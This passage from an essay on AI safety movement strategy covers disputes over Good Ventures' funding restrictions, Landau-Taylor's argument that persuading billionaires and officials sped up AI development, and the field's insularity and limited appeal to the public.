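His strongest evidence is a rule that he says excluded his own organisation. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's fundraising appeal from late 2024, which said Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for any group that did "almost any amount" of rationalist community building, even if there was a strong case for the rest of its work. If this is accurate, Good Ventures was excluding whole groups because of their association with rationalist community building.

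Habryka's organisation lost money under this policy, so he has both inside knowledge and a grievance. The podcast's hosts acknowledged that their episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

Muehlhauser had already answered some of these criticisms. He confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. But he rejected the claim that it avoided anything even slightly right of centre, and said Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He thought that millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but that there were too few promising projects to fund. Habryka replied that Muehlhauser didn't know most of the people who could do this work, partly because of the funders' earlier choices.

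Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much other donors could make up for. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own AI policy team. Habryka stood by his overall figure but conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy, where he knew less.

Moskovitz's motives are also in dispute. In the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one reader pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the focus on reputation an oversimplification. The reader thought he also felt morally responsible for what his money did, and found it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Another reader, responding to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, admitted to knowing little about the dispute but suspected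 that Moskovitz mainly had a moral objection to views about race that the reader had seen rationalists defend. If so, Good Ventures' withdrawal did not result from the pursuit of respectability, because a donor can refuse to support something he thinks is wrong whether or not it affects his reputation.

The founders' decline also had causes unrelated to any donor's image, such as MIRI's failed research programme and Oxford's freeze on FHI, whose most important funder was Open Philanthropy. Other early researchers moved to AI companies or governments and no longer needed grants.

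Habryka is right that a donor this large can narrow a field without intending to, since people who depend on the money will guess what he dislikes and avoid it. In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider work on whether AI systems could have moral status, which it had previously declined to fund, and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. This suggests that the restrictions had been real and that Moskovitz and Tuna were willing to reconsider them.

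### Billionaires and officials before the public

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) criticizes the field's most impressive supporters. He argues that convincing a powerful person that superintelligence is achievable and enormously powerful also gives that person a reason to build it. He notes that Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at a MIRI event, and that Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Like Yudkowsky, he complains that OpenAI followed the San Juan conference. Open Philanthropy then funded OpenAI, and effective altruism leaders invited AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

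Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, why raising awareness wouldn't just speed up AI. Both already knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh this risk. This is his recollection of a private conversation, though he was well placed to have it as a long-standing member of the wider rationalist community.

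He predicts that governments will react as the entrepreneurs did. If advocates persuade the United States that AI is too powerful to leave to private companies, he expects the government to fund and organise the research itself, probably through the military. The prediction looks doubtful so far, since the most visible American responses in 2026 were testing agreements and a voluntary accord. But fear of falling behind could still push officials toward a government programme.

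Landau-Taylor also sees no point in delaying superintelligence, because he thinks American institutions are getting worse and would handle it less competently in 2035 than in 2025. A reader discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* replied that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower progress would give people longer to learn from them. Researchers could also use the time to work on alignment, and their results would accumulate even if the government got worse. These replies answer his objection to delay but don't address his account of how the companies began.

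His alternative is to improve universities, companies and government in general, not to appeal to the public. The magazine Transformer comes closer to that criticism in an article on the field's insularity, though the article is mainly about researchers' isolation from academia. It reports that when David Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also largely funded the field the article criticises and has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024.

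There is a decent case for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likened to three years in other fields. But researchers who avoid outside review give up some of the trust it earns scientists. And although the field's leaders wanted famous signatories, many of its researchers didn't bother to write papers for ordinary academics, which fits poorly with the claim that the field cared too much about looking respectable.

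Even MIRI, the loudest critic of polite advocacy, chose policymakers and their staff as its main audience. It also wanted to reach the public through books and interviews, but decided not to invest in protests or grassroots campaigning, which it thought other groups would do better. The public might have been receptive. In one survey, 55 per cent of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and only 12 per cent disagreed. But extinction ranks low among people's worries, so many may have agreed with the statement without caring much about it.

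Advocates would have struggled to build a mass movement before ChatGPT, when most people had little reason to think about advanced AI. Muehlhauser also argues that dozens of people working behind the scenes for years produced most of the practical progress, including government testing institutes, companies' safety policies and controls on chip exports. Yet he thinks the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk is a lack of political will, and elected officials are usually more willing to act when their voters demand it.
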